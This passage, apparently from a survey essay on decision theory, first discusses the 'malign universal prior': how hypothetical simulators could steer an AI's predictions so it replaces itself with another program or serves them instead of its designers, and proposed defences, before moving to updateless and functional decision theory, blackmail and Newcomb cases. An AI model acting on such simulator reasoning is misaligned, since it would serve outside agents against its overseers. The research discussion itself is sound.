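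Kosoy calls this an acausal attack and thinks it also threatens reasoners that don't use the universal prior. In a review of Xu's post, she imagines a highly intelligent being who wakes in a chalk circle with no memories. Seven wizards say they have summoned it to save their world. It soon understands their physics, but can't use it to explain why it is the summoned being instead of a milkmaid in a nearby village. It works out what kinds of civilisation tend to arise in simple universes and finds that many would want to simulate a being in exactly its position. It concludes that these simulators are its true summoners and sets out to serve them. The story only works if the reasoner prefers simple explanations, states its hypotheses in terms of its own observations, and is clever enough to guess what distant civilisations want, but the reasoner doesn't have to use Solomonoff's formula.

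An AI may discover that simulators deceived it only after it has done what they wanted. In Kosoy's example, the simulators make the AI predict that something wonderful will happen if it replaces itself with a different program, and something horrible if it does not. By the time the wonderful thing fails to happen, the replacement is already in control. Filan suggests a version in which the AI predicts disaster if it ever departs from a certain course of action. It never departs, so it never finds out that the prediction was false.

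AIXI can get stuck in this way even if nobody is threatening it. The universal prior depends on which computer is used to measure the length of programs, and in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) choose that computer badly to construct what they call a dogmatic prior. They show that for any computable policy, some version of this prior keeps AIXI following the policy as long as it continues to earn a reasonable reward. The prior assigns a high probability to AIXI never receiving any reward again if it departs from the policy, so AIXI never departs from it and never discovers that the prior is wrong.

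### Evidence or attack

Wyeth at first thought that none of this amounted to an attack, because the universal prior is supposed to describe sound reasoning from evidence. On this view, a sound reasoner who concludes that she is probably simulated and that the simulators will interfere is responding to her evidence, and everyone else should take the possibility seriously too.

Kosoy accepts part of this. In her discussion with Christiano under Xu's post, she imagines that a constant of physics has exactly the value simulators would prefer, and that nothing else explains it. It would then be reasonable to draw conclusions about simulators. Yudkowsky made a similar point to Christiano in the comments on his Arbital article. If distant agents really do run a million copies of an AI, the AI is right to think it is probably one of them, so a safeguard that removes only false beliefs would not remove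 this one.

Wyeth changed his mind after conversations at a conference, particularly with Sam Eisenstat. We know that anything reasoning about our universe is part of it, and so receives its data through a sensor attached to a reasoner. The universal prior does not include this knowledge. Under that prior, the data could as easily come from the inside of a star, and a hypothesis needs extra bits to place the source in a robot or a brain. The simulation hypothesis supplies much of that information in few bits, because simulators would copy only decision-makers. It therefore gains weight by explaining something that an embedded reasoner would take for granted. Wyeth compares this to an argument for God that a dualist might find persuasive: it is surprising to be a thinking being and not a rock, and a creator who cares about thinking beings would explain it.

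With the invented figures, if both hypotheses needed the same number of bits to locate the observer, only the laws and starting conditions would count, and the odds would become 2^50 to 1 in favour of the ordinary universe. Kosoy developed infra-Bayesian physicalism partly to get rid of bridge rules. She says it removes the simulators' astronomical advantage, though not the simulation hypotheses themselves. Christiano agreed that this would remove one advantage but doubted that it would solve the problem.

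Even an agent that knows it is part of the world can be outnumbered by its copies. In *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* (2017), Jessica Taylor imagines aliens who use some of their galaxies to build physical planets like Earth, which she calls zoos. If there are many zoos, most people who see what we see live in one, and the aliens can control what happens there at the crucial moment. Similarly, David Matolcsi (2024) argues that Christiano's argument doesn't need the universal prior and can be replaced by a simpler, more general one. Wyeth's change of mind therefore bears on the advantage simulators get from short descriptions. An agent that counts copies as a thirder does would still have the causal agent's original reason to comply.

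Dai and Wyeth also disagree about how much the number of simulations matters under the universal prior. Dai supposes that a civilisation runs a trillion simulations, each about as easy to specify as the real planet, so that together they far outweigh it. Wyeth denies that a trillion simulations get a trillion times the weight of one. Picking out one simulation from a trillion takes about 40 bits, which divides that simulation's weight by about a trillion. Dai's conclusion holds only if it takes roughly as many bits to pick out the real planet in its own universe.

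### Whether the simulators could succeed

Wyeth still thinks the universal prior is probably not malign in practice. The simulators' universe must be simple, yet produce intelligent life fairly quickly, since pointing to a very late time takes more bits. Its inhabitants must have enormous computing power and want to spend some of it on universes they will never see. They may have to coordinate with other simulators who want different things, and the target must be able to work out what the simulators want. An agent who keeps expecting interference at important moments, and keeps finding none, should gradually stop expecting it, though Wyeth concedes that this could take many years.

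John Wentworth's objection under Xu's post relies on a proven property of the universal prior. If some program generates the data, after enough observations the agent predicts about as well as that program. Simulators who want to keep their influence must therefore keep predicting correctly. The guarantee does not apply when the agent's own predictions affect what it observes, because no program can compute the universal prior. Christiano replied that the simulators could wait for an important decision on which the agent gets no feedback until it is too late.

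Michael Cohen doubts that the simulators could control the output at all. In *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like* (2021), he points out that the simulators cannot see what the program containing them prints. For every rule that turns some event in their universe into a 1, an equally short rule turns it into a 0. Christiano answered that guessing wrong half the time carries a penalty of only one bit, and that the rule that reads one particular camera is just as arbitrary. The simulators can also write the same message in many places, so that many possible rules would pick it up.

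Cohen then estimated that the simulators would need 96 bits: 18 for a civilisation to emerge, 18 for the output not to have started too soon, 40 for the civilisation to guess correctly how to control the output, and 20 for it to want to do so and to turn deceptive at the right time. An honest program could get the same anthropic update by searching directly for data that matter to important decisions, which he estimated would take about 30 bits. These figures favour the honest program by 2^66 to one. Christiano thought that a program would need no more bits to search for deliberate signals from a civilisation than to search for important decisions, and Cohen agreed that this would save the simulators many bits. Each bit in these guesses doubles or halves the odds, and the two men never agreed on which total was smaller.

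*Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* (2024), by the blogger nostalgebraist, raises a different objection. The simulators would have influence over the universal prior, but they live inside a program, and no program can compute that prior, so they cannot simulate anyone who uses it. They can simulate people who use a practical approximation. But a practical method would favour fast programs, and a program that computes a whole universe before printing anything is very slow, so the simulators would have no influence over the priors they can study. One reply was that rough reasoning might be enough, since an expert on a government panel can work out how to sway the government without building a copy of it. Nostalgebraist answered that when a system contains a model of itself, a small error of approximation can change the result completely.

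### Whether an agent can refuse to be influenced

Yudkowsky advised that most AI systems should not think about distant superintelligences at all. Christiano replied that if humans can imagine such scenarios, it seems futile to try to stop a sophisticated AI from considering them. A commenter on Wyeth's post proposed that an agent could instead think about the simulators but refuse to do what they want. The commenter argued that simulators will copy an agent only if doing so will change what she does. If it would not, they have no reason to copy her, and the simulation hypothesis becomes improbable. The same argument supports refusing a blackmailer who can predict the answer.

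Another commenter objected that malign hypotheses look to the agent like ordinary beliefs about the world. She needs beliefs to choose any act, and the suspicion that she is being manipulated through them would be one more belief. The strength of this objection depends on what she can see of her own reasoning. If her model of the world includes the simulators and what they want, she can recognise the demand and could have a policy of refusing it. A causal agent would still comply, because she thinks she is probably a copy and will be punished as a result of refusing. But her model may predict only that every act except one leads to disaster. She then has no demand to recognise, and a policy of disregarding such predictions would make her disregard real disasters too.

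In a comment on Taylor's post, Kosoy suggested another way to resist. An agent who cares about the wider world should give most weight to the copy whose choices matter most. Suppose complying means giving up something worth 1,000,000 units, which only the original really has. If s is 99.9%, complying has an expected loss of 0.1% × 1,000,000 = 1,000 units and an expected reward of 99.9, so she refuses on ordinary expected value, without needing a special policy. But if the odds that she is simulated are 2^50 to one, the expected loss falls to less than a billionth of a unit, and she complies.

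The agent must also know what she values. In many proposals, an AI learns its goals by observing a human teacher or working out what its programmers want. Kosoy points out that simulators who can alter the AI's predictions about the teacher can alter the goals it learns. Yudkowsky has the same worry about an AI that cares about whoever is causing the keystrokes it detects. If it becomes convinced that a simulator is causing them, it will try to serve the simulator.

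The agent could also stop to ask for guidance whenever its hypotheses disagree about what to do. Kosoy objects that an agent that stops for every tiny conflict will never do anything, so it has to ignore hypotheses below some probability. Christiano roughly estimates that this approach fails once the malign hypotheses have more than 99.9999999% of the probability, so the true hypothesis must be within about 30 bits of them. In the invented example it is 50 bits behind, so the agent would obey the simulators without asking.

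## Choosing a policy before seeing the threat

A causal agent can protect herself from blackmail by committing to refuse, but only if she commits before the blackmailer studies her. An agent who uses policy selection doesn't need to commit in advance. She works out what she would have wanted to commit to before she observed anything, and does it even if she never made the commitment.

### Ranking policies instead of acts

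A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every observation the agent might make. EDT and CDT rank the acts available to an agent who has already observed x. Policy selection ranks whole policies by their expected value before the observation, and the agent then does whatever the best policy prescribes for x. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, give a version for each of the standard theories. With π for a policy and π(x) for the act it assigns to x:

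Updateless EDT: find the π with the highest E(V | POLICY = π), then do π(x)

Updateless CDT: find the π with the highest E(V | do(POLICY = π)), then do π(x)

Neither formula contains the term OBS = x, which is why theorists call these theories updateless. MacDermott and colleagues point out that dropping this term matters as much as switching from acts to policies. An agent who ranked policies but kept OBS = x would consider only scenarios in which the blackmailer's letter has arrived, and would still pay.

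In mechanical blackmail, an updateless agent compares the policy of paying if a letter comes with the policy of refusing. Refusing is better as long as the blackmailer wrongly threatens fewer than 0.1% of refusers, so the agent refuses even if a letter reaches her by mistake. Against a less accurate blackmailer, she pays.

An evidential agent that chooses its policy before any letter arrives also refuses to pay in response to the termite letter. Homeowners who would pay have termites as often as those who would refuse, so a policy of paying is not evidence that the house is free of termites and only adds the cost of paying.

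Choosing a policy in advance may seem to ignore what the agent learns later. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill (2019) imagines someone who expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus, but has since tasted both and prefers hummus. He says that she should choose avocado if she is judged by her earlier opinions, and that this is absurd. Abram Demski replied that the best policy, even before she tasted them, was to choose whichever she turned out to like.

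Demski's reply works whenever an agent's response to an observation matters only in the cases where she makes that observation. The expected value of a policy is then a sum with a separate term for each observation:

E(V | POLICY = π) = Σ P(x) × E(V | ACT = π(x), OBS = x)

To maximise the sum, she chooses the best act for each x separately, as an agent who updates would. The two methods recommend different acts only when her response to one observation affects what happens in cases where she doesn't make that observation. A predictor creates this effect, since the target's response to a letter helps determine whether she gets one.

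Another example is Newcomb's problem with both boxes transparent. The predictor puts $1,000,000 in box B only if it forecasts that the agent will take that box alone on seeing it full. An agent who follows EDT or CDT takes both boxes whatever she sees. If the forecasts are 99% accurate, her expected winnings are 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000. An updateless agent leaves the $1,000 behind when she sees the million and takes it when she doesn't, so her expected winnings are 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010. An evidential agent would pay a predictor to keep box B shut, but the updateless agent therefore has no reason to.

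### Where an updateless causal agent still loses

Updateless CDT works in these cases because the predictor studies the agent's policy, so a different policy would have caused a different forecast. In retro blackmail, however, the researcher works from the agent's original code, which the agent's current policy cannot causally influence. Soares and Fallenstein point out that an agent using updateless CDT therefore still pays.

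It also still defects against its twin. Neither twin observes anything before choosing, so choosing a policy is the same as choosing an act. Changing one twin's policy does not cause the other's to change.

| | Mechanical blackmail | Termite letter | Transparent Newcomb | Twins' dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | pays | refuses | takes both boxes | defects |
| EDT | pays | pays | takes both boxes | cooperates |
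| Updateless CDT | refuses | refuses | takes one box | defects |
| Updateless EDT | refuses | refuses | takes one box | cooperates |

Updateless EDT gets the results that critics of the standard theories want in all four columns. It should also refuse in retro blackmail, because the agent's policy is evidence about what the researcher will find in the original code. MacDermott and colleagues think that it is probably an adequate substitute for FDT and that the two disagree only in cases that philosophers consider poorly defined, such as the smoking case. But it still relies on correlations, so anyone who thinks that EDT confuses correlation with control will want another explanation of why the twin's choice should count.

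### Plans, dispositions and hypothetical commitments

Philosophers had proposed similar ideas well before the term "updateless" was in use. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), Gauthier argued that a rational person would become a constrained maximiser, who keeps her side of a mutually beneficial bargain with people she expects to keep theirs, even when she could gain by cheating. Under his later test, an agent should carry out a commitment only if she is better off than if she had never made it. Policy selection has no such test, so an agent whose policy is to refuse threats should stand firm against a single mistaken threat, whereas under Gauthier's test she should give in.

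In his theory of resolute choice (1990), Edward McClennen holds that it can be rational to carry out a plan even after it has become harmful to do so. A blackmail target who planned to refuse can therefore rationally refuse. But *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* (2026) argues that theories based on actual plans or dispositions fail in situations the agent did not anticipate when she formed them. For example, a target who has never thought about blackmail has no plan for responding to it.

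Christopher Meacham's cohesive decision theory avoids this problem by telling the agent to act as she would have bound herself to act. *Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham 2010) argues for looking beyond the standard theories partly with an example that has no predictor. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before, and offers them to Eve faster and faster, so that he finishes within two minutes. The whole apple is worth 1 to her, and each piece is worth its share of that. But if she accepts infinitely many pieces, she will lose her place in the Garden of Eden, a loss she values at 10. Whatever she does about the other pieces, she gains by accepting the one in front of her, so she accepts them all and ends up with 1 − 10 = −9. If she had had a policy of accepting only the first ten, she would have ended up with about 0.999 and kept her place.

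Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne, who devised this example, attribute Eve's loss to her inability to bind herself, not to standard decision theory. Their defence assumes what Meacham calls the Binding Principle, which says that a bad result doesn't count against a theory if it arises only for agents who cannot bind themselves. The principle would also excuse CDT's losses in Newcomb's problem and in mechanical blackmail, because a causal agent who could bind herself early enough would avoid both. Meacham rejects the principle. If he is right, defenders of CDT cannot dismiss these losses by saying that the agent should have committed herself earlier.

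Updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, combines policy selection with the idea that an agent chooses the output of her decision algorithm, and so takes account of every place where that algorithm runs. This second idea is meant to deal with twins and retro blackmail. UDT's policy selection is close to Meacham's proposal, and the objections to policy selection apply to both theories.

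### The bomb in the box

Schwarz objects that policy selection counts a benefit the target can no longer get. In his example, she can escape ruin by paying $1 and is certain she will never face a similar situation, so refusing cannot deter anyone. "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table," he writes. A policy of refusing does well because of the cases in which no threat arrives, and she already knows she is not in one of them.

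MacAskill describes a higher-stakes case called Bomb. An agent must take one of two open boxes. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. Left contains a bomb that will slowly burn the agent to death if she takes it. A long-dead predictor put the bomb in Left if she forecast that the agent would take Right, and left the box empty if she forecast Left. The predictor errs only once in a trillion trillion cases, and she left a note saying that she forecast Right. The agent is the last person in the universe, and nobody will ever predict her choices again.

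Under both CDT and EDT, the agent pays $100 and lives. But with a policy of taking Right, she loses $100 almost every time, while with a policy of taking Left, she loses nothing unless the predictor errs. Left is the better policy unless death by the bomb is at least a trillion trillion times as bad as losing $100. If death is less bad than that, she should take the box with the bomb in it under policy selection.

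MacAskill thinks this violates a basic constraint on any decision theory, which he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. Under this constraint, an agent who is certain what each option will bring should choose the best one. Most people would accept a much greater risk of death than one in a trillion trillion to save $100, for example by driving to a cheaper shop. But this agent can see the bomb, so unlike the driver, she knows how her choice will turn out.

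The case does not specify what the predictor's simulation of the agent saw. Dai pointed out in the comments that if the simulation saw an empty Left box, it would have taken Left. In that case the bomb must be the result of an error, and even under UDT the agent should take Right. The objection works only if the predictor forecast what the agent would do on seeing a bomb. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* rewrites the case to make this explicit and accepts that the agent would have wanted to commit to taking Left.

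Demski defends taking Left by comparing the agent to a gambler who makes an excellent bet and loses. The gambler now knows the result, but that does not show the bet was foolish. He also argues that a decision problem should include an account of how agents get into it, and that we should judge a theory by how its followers do over that whole process. Almost nobody who would take Left ever sees a bomb there. If someone had put a bomb in Left without making a forecast, an updateless agent would take Right like everyone else.

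One weakness of the comparison with gambling is that a gambler who has lost must pay because the bet is over, while the agent in Bomb has not yet lost anything and can still walk away for $100. Demski needs to show that she should go through with a losing bet when nothing forces her to. He answers that choosing Left on seeing the bomb is part of the policy that gave her such good odds. If she were someone who would back out, the predictor would almost certainly have put a bomb in Left.

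Dai thinks that one version of MacAskill's argument succeeds against UDT, at least for human beings. Suppose the predictor's simulation also saw a bomb, so that the agent cannot tell whether she is the simulation or the real person. If she cares only about what happens to herself, she can reason that her choice makes no difference to her if she is the simulation, and that Left will kill her if she is real. She should therefore take Right. UDT assigns utility to whole histories of the world without marking which person in them is "me", so it cannot represent this kind of selfishness and in effect requires her to care about her copies.

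Another commenter replied that even a selfish person would want to commit to Left before opening her eyes. Dai agreed, but said she could answer that she had made no such commitment. He was not sure how to reply to that unless someone could show that her values were wrong. He thought the problem matters less for artificial agents, because their designers don't have to give them such values.

### Two ways of measuring success

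Both sides say their agents do better, and each is right by its own measure. Suppose a blackmailer studies 100,000 people who would pay and 100,000 who would refuse. She threatens every payer and mistakenly threatens 0.09% of refusers. As before, she demands $1,000, and exposure would cost the victim $1,000,000.

| | People threatened | Average loss among everyone studied | Average loss among those threatened |
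|---|---|---|---|
| Payers | 100,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Refusers | 90 | $900 | $1,000,000 |

Advocates of policy selection compare average outcomes across all agents, threatened or not, while their critics compare only those who have been threatened. Schwarz agrees that refusers do better on the first comparison, but he thinks it is fairer to put agents in a wide range of decision problems and compare their results, regardless of how the problems came about. Payers do better on that test because every agent being compared has already received a blackmail letter.

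In a reply on the online forum LessWrong, the user dxu argued that the person considering the threat might be real or might be only a hypothetical person in the blackmailer's forecast. If she would refuse, she is very likely hypothetical, because a good predictor seldom threatens a real person who would refuse. Schwarz answered that he is sure he is real, and that nothing he does could make him merely hypothetical. He could see what dxu probably meant but found no argument that it mattered to rational choice.

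Soares and Fallenstein describe the idea more cautiously. An updateless agent acts as if it couldn't tell whether it was really seeing the virus or was only part of the blackmailer's prediction. It doesn't have to believe that it might be unreal, and the advice to refuse follows from the policy calculation whether or not it does. But the calculation doesn't show that Schwarz is using the wrong test.

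MacAskill doubts that the average across a population favours any one theory, because which theory is best to have depends on the world. If people burned followers of FDT at the stake, for example, it would be better to follow another theory. He also thinks FDT's defenders conflate the question of which acts are right with the question of which ways of deciding are good to have. Under what he calls global CDT, one judges acts, characters and rules separately by their effects. It may then be best to be the sort of person who refuses blackmailers, even though paying is the right act once the threat has arrived.

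Demski replied that his measure, the expected value of a policy under the probabilities that define the problem, is more precise than MacAskill allows. Like Yudkowsky and Soares, he also objects to CDT and EDT because their followers would often choose to face later problems with a different theory, whereas an updateless agent would not.

Principles like Guaranteed Payoffs also extend awkwardly from single acts to sequences. In *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory*, Schwarz discusses the principle that one should not choose an act one knows to be worse than some identifiable alternative. According to Arif Ahmed, whatever supports this principle for single acts also supports it for sequences of acts. Eve follows the principle each time she takes a piece of apple but violates it over the whole sequence, since she knows that refusing every piece would leave her better off. A critic of policy selection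 must therefore explain why a guaranteed loss matters so much for one act but not for a series.

*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* tries to end the dispute by treating the two sides as answering different questions. Decision theory would identify rational choices, and "commitment theory" would identify the situations in which people should make their future selves choose irrationally. The agent in Bomb could then agree with MacAskill that taking Left is irrational but take it anyway, out of loyalty to her earlier self. This may settle which side can call its choice "rational", but the agent still has to decide whether to be loyal.

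### Paying after the coin has landed

An updateless agent loses in Bomb only if an almost infallible predictor makes a mistake, but in a case called counterfactual mugging she loses half the time. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (Casper, 2020) describes a version with small sums. An honest predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he gives the agent $10, but only if he predicts that she would have paid him $1 on tails. The coin lands tails, and he explains the arrangement and asks her for $1.

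Policy of paying: 0.5 × $10 − 0.5 × $1 = $4.50

Policy of refusing: $0

An updateless agent therefore pays. *Another attempt to explain UDT* describes this reasoning using two universes, one for each result of the toss. The agent gives both equal weight even after she learns which one she is in. An agent following CDT or EDT keeps her dollar, because the coin has landed tails and paying can no longer get her anything.

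Refusing a blackmailer at least helps explain why so few blackmailers threaten refusers. The agent who pays after this coin toss gets nothing in return, and never will if the predictor doesn't come back. If the sums were 10,000 times larger, she would hand over $10,000 because she would have received $100,000 had the coin landed the other way. Anyone who finds this absurd has a reason to reject policy selection, even if they like its advice about blackmail, because the advice to pay here follows from the same formula.

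Some cases with this structure make the policy look more sensible. In one, named after the philosopher Derek Parfit, a driver finds a traveller dying in the desert and will take her to the city only if he predicts that she will pay him $1,000 on arrival. Once she is there, he cannot make her pay. A traveller who follows CDT or EDT would keep the money, so the driver leaves her in the desert, whereas he rescues an updateless traveller because she would pay. Here too, the agent pays when refusing would no longer affect the benefit she is paying for. But she has at least received that benefit, and many people will feel that she owes the driver the money.

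### How early the standpoint should be

An agent using policy selection has to decide which earlier standpoint to judge policies from. If she chooses the moment just after the blackmail letter arrives, she will pay. An earlier standpoint requires her to ignore more of what she has learned.

Policy selection does not settle how much arithmetic the agent should pretend not to know. In counterfactual mugging with a coin, the obvious standpoint is the moment before the toss. If the predictor instead uses a distant digit of π and asks for money when the digit is odd, someone who hasn't calculated the digit would consider odd and even equally likely and would want to commit to paying, but someone who already knew all of arithmetic would know that the digit could never have been even and would see no benefit in paying.

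Nor can she make the problem go away by choosing a very early standpoint. Imagine a young woman who is 99.99% sure that any blackmailer she meets will be a skilled predictor who spares refusers. She gives the remaining 0.01% to the possibility that blackmailers threaten everyone. Years later she sees overwhelming evidence that they do threaten everyone, and then a letter arrives. It seems that she should now pay. But a skilled predictor could fake such evidence, and would do so if he expected it to make her pay. From her early standpoint, her expected losses are:

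Pay if the evidence appears: $1,000

Refuse even then: 0.0001 × $1,000,000 = $100

So she refuses. A skilled predictor would not have bothered to fake evidence for someone who refuses, so she can infer that the evidence is genuine. She is now certain that refusing will cost her $1,000,000, but she still acts on her early opinion. If that opinion was well founded, she has been unlucky, like the agent in Bomb, but if it was a naive guess, nothing she has learned since can correct its effect on her choice.

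This is an example of what Martín Soto calls a trapped prior. In *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, Soto (2024) shares the intuition behind policy selection and accepts that policy selection is exactly what an agent needs if she only wants to maximise expected value by a given prior. But he suspects that updateless agents would do worse on average in complex environments, partly because of trapped priors and partly because agents who start with different priors may fail to coordinate. An agent could also update on some facts and not others, which Soto discusses in a later post on "partial updatelessness", but she would then need a way to decide which facts to ignore.

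In the comments on Soto's first post, one commenter objected that trapped priors are the sort of fault updatelessness should cure, because an agent could include in her prior the possibility that it leaves something out. The reply was that this helps, but that any prior can cover only so much, which is far less than the agent would need to know to commit herself to anything permanently.

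## Choosing the output of one's own decision procedure

An agent who chooses her policy in advance can refuse an ordinary blackmailer. But if she still reasons causally, she pays a blackmailer who works from an old copy of her code, and she defects against her twin. The copy's output and the twin's choice both match her own choice, but she doesn't cause either. In the second repair, she compares her options by imagining that her decision procedure has a different output, and that everything that runs or models the procedure changes with it, rather than by imagining a different physical act.

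Soares and Fallenstein credit this idea to Yudkowsky and the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn, who reached it independently. Yudkowsky presented it in his timeless decision theory of 2010, and Spohn in a 2012 article on why causal decision theorists should take one box. Soares and Levinstein describe functional decision theory (FDT) as a successor to timeless decision theory and a generalisation of Wei Dai's UDT.

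### Two calculators

Yudkowsky and Soares picture two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, each working out 6288 + 1048. Anyone who sees 7336 on one display can be fairly sure that the other shows the same. Neither calculator affects the other, but their displays match because both depend on the same sum. The calculators may differ in design and need not share a history. If humans and aliens had each discovered arithmetic, their calculators would agree too.

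Two systems are subjunctively dependent when they compute, or model, the same function. A predictor who works out what an agent will do is related to the agent in this way, as are two calculators working out the same sum. Ordinary causal dependence is a special case. For example, a scribe in Paris who copies down what a calculator shows would have written something different if the calculator had shown something different. Coincidental similarities do not count. If the Paris calculator and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink, buying a green one in Paris would not have changed the colour of the one in Tokyo. Yudkowsky and Soares think the link between smoking and cancer in the smoking case is like the shared colour, because whatever causes the cancer does not work out what the smoker will decide. An FDT agent therefore smokes, but takes one box in Newcomb's problem.

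Their formula for FDT closely resembles the one for CDT:

CDT: choose the act a with the highest E(V | do(ACT = a), OBS = x)

FDT: choose the act a with the highest E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

P stands for the agent's probabilities, G for her graph of what depends on what, and FDT(P, G, x) for the output of her decision procedure when she has those beliefs and observes x. The do-operator works as before, but it now changes a variable upstream of the act, so the change also affects predictions of her act and the acts of her copies.

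An FDT agent uses the observation x only to identify which output she is choosing. Unlike a causal agent, she can therefore imagine scenarios in which she sees something else.

The graph G has to contain a variable for the output of a procedure that takes G as an input. Yudkowsky and Soares say this is harmless. An agent can refer to an output without knowing its value, and a theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene shows how to build structures that refer to themselves in this way.

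### What the agent imagines

Mechanical blackmail needs two variables for the agent's procedure: its output if a letter arrives and its output if none does. In Yudkowsky and Soares's graph, the connections work like this:

- The output for a letter determines what the blackmailer predicts, and so whether she starts the program.
- The blackmailer's decision determines which of the two outputs the agent's body carries out.
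- The blackmailer's decision and the agent's act together determine how much the agent loses.

With the letter in her hand, the agent compares two outputs her decision procedure could give for a letter. If the output is "pay", the blackmailer foresees this and starts the program, and she loses $1,000. If the output is "refuse", a perfect blackmailer foresees this too and leaves the program off, so no letter comes and she loses nothing. She refuses because that output has the better outcome.

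So when she imagines refusing, she imagines never having received the letter she is holding. Schwarz points out that she judges refusal by scenarios in which she does not refuse anybody. He thinks defenders of FDT should stop describing this as imagining the act and instead say that the agent supposes only that FDT has a certain output. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the causal agent's scenarios are no more realistic, since they include perfect predictors who make mistakes.

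In retro blackmail, where the researcher works from the agent's original code, a causal agent considers all four combinations of its own choice about the patch and the modelled version's. An FDT agent considers only two, because the same code produces both choices:

| Output of the original code | Modelled version | Agent | Agent's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Install the patch | installs it, so no virus | installs it | nothing |
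| Decline the patch | declines it, so virus released | declines it and pays | $100 million |

A causal agent that has declined the patch will say that if it had accepted, the researcher would have released the virus, with a loss of $150 million. An FDT agent will say that the researcher would have foreseen the patch and not released the virus. An agent that has used FDT from the start does not need the patch, because its original code also refuses the demand, and the researcher can foresee that just as easily.

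For a trade, suppose a distant partner will produce 3 units for an agent if its model of her gives up 1 unit for its goals. The model is right 90% of the time, whatever she does. An FDT agent calculates:

Giving: 0.9 × 3 − 1 = 1.7

Keeping: 0.1 × 3 = 0.3

She gives because, when she imagines keeping her unit, she imagines that the partner's model of her keeps it too and the partner therefore probably produces nothing, although no signal has passed between them. This calculation takes the partner's rule as given. The partner has a reason to follow such a rule only if her giving depends on it, so each must reason about the other's reasoning.

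Yudkowsky and Soares deny that an agent who reasons like this has false beliefs about causation, since she knows that her choice has no causal effect on her partner or the past. They add that if the world is deterministic, an agent who follows causal decision theory also has only one act she can really take, so she too must imagine something that will not happen in order to compare her options. They argue that if it is a mistake to speak of controlling a procedure's output, it is equally a mistake to speak of controlling one's act.

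### Two separable changes

MacDermott and colleagues use mechanised causal graphs to show that FDT differs from CDT in two ways, and that a theory can adopt either one without the other. They add a second variable to an ordinary causal graph for each existing variable, representing the rule that sets its value. For a decision, that rule is the agent's policy. They let predictions depend on the policy instead of the act.

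This avoids a contradiction in some versions of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. An agent might take only box B if she sees that it is empty, and both boxes if she sees that it is full. If the predictor fills box B exactly when it forecasts one-boxing, its forecast of her act will always be wrong. But it can correctly forecast what she would do if she saw a full box, since that is a fact about her policy.

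In these graphs, FDT uses the same formula as updateless CDT, E(V | do(POLICY = π)). They differ in what else changes when the policy does. Suppose the agent and her twin run on separate machines, each of which compiles its program from the same source code. Updateless CDT treats a change in the agent's policy as a change to the compiled program on her machine, which leaves her twin as it was, whereas FDT treats it as a change to what the code compiles to on every machine, which changes her twin too.

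A theory could also adopt the wider notion of dependence but keep updating on observations. MacDermott and colleagues know of no earlier description of such a theory, though they see some similarity to Spohn's. The following table gives their verdicts on the first three problems and applies the same reasoning to blackmail:

| | Policy selection only | Wider dependence only | Both (FDT) |
|---|---|---|---|
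| Newcomb's problem | takes one box | takes one box | takes one box |
| Transparent Newcomb | takes one box | takes both boxes | takes one box |
| Twins' dilemma | defects | cooperates | cooperates |
| Mechanical blackmail | refuses | pays | refuses |
| Retro blackmail, patch on offer | declines patch | installs patch | installs patch |
| Retro blackmail, virus released | pays | pays | refuses |

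An agent therefore needs only policy selection to handle mechanical blackmail, and only wider dependence to handle the twins' dilemma. In retro blackmail, wider dependence is enough to make her install the patch, but if she hasn't installed it and already sees the virus, she needs both changes to refuse. To trade with a distant partner, she needs only wider dependence, unless she has already learned what the partner will do, in which case she needs both changes.

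### Supposing that a fixed computation came out differently

A procedure's output for given inputs is as fixed as the sum of 6288 and 1048. If an FDT agent refuses, then supposing that her procedure outputs "pay" is like supposing that the sum is 3159. She needs such a supposition, called a logical counterfactual, for every option she rejects. Philosophers call conditionals that begin with an impossible supposition counterpossibles. Yudkowsky and Soares say that FDT's main drawback compared with CDT is that there is no satisfactory account of them.

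Schwarz doubts that any such account will give FDT what it needs. Mathematicians suppose impossible things in proofs by contradiction. For example, they suppose that there is a largest prime, derive a contradiction, and conclude that there isn't one. But anything follows from a contradiction, so an agent who reasoned this way could draw any conclusion about what would happen if her procedure paid blackmailers, including that nobody would threaten her.

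He also doubts that her numbers would still be probabilities. She presumably stays certain of elementary arithmetic, which entails that her supposition is false, so she would be certain of some claims while denying what follows from them. It is also unclear how far the supposed change should spread. If her procedure refuses blackmailers and also takes one box in Newcomb's problem, should she hold the second fact fixed when she imagines changing the first? If she doesn't, FDT may recommend an act in one problem because of the benefits of a different act in another.

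Yudkowsky and Soares think this difficulty is technical, since people seem to cope with it. Mathematicians reason sensibly about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, even though that may turn out to be impossible. Yudkowsky and Soares's formula also assumes that the agent has the graph G, which represents how a change in the output spreads, just as CDT assumes that she has a causal graph.

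There are established ways to learn a causal graph. MacDermott and colleagues describe how a causal agent could in principle learn one by finding similar agents who face the same problem, assigning them acts at random, and recording what happens. Nobody can similarly assign a random output to a function everywhere it runs. MacDermott and colleagues conclude that we cannot yet say, even in principle, how an FDT agent could find out what she needs to know.

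In reply to MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, Abram Demski concedes that the problem would seem damning if some other theory avoided it, but he doubts that any does, since CDT also takes its graph as given. He suggests that a robot playing many rounds against an exact simulation of itself might find it easier to learn that it controls the simulation than that the two run on separate computers. This might explain how an agent could come to believe it has such control, but the causal theorist will say that the robot has learned something false.

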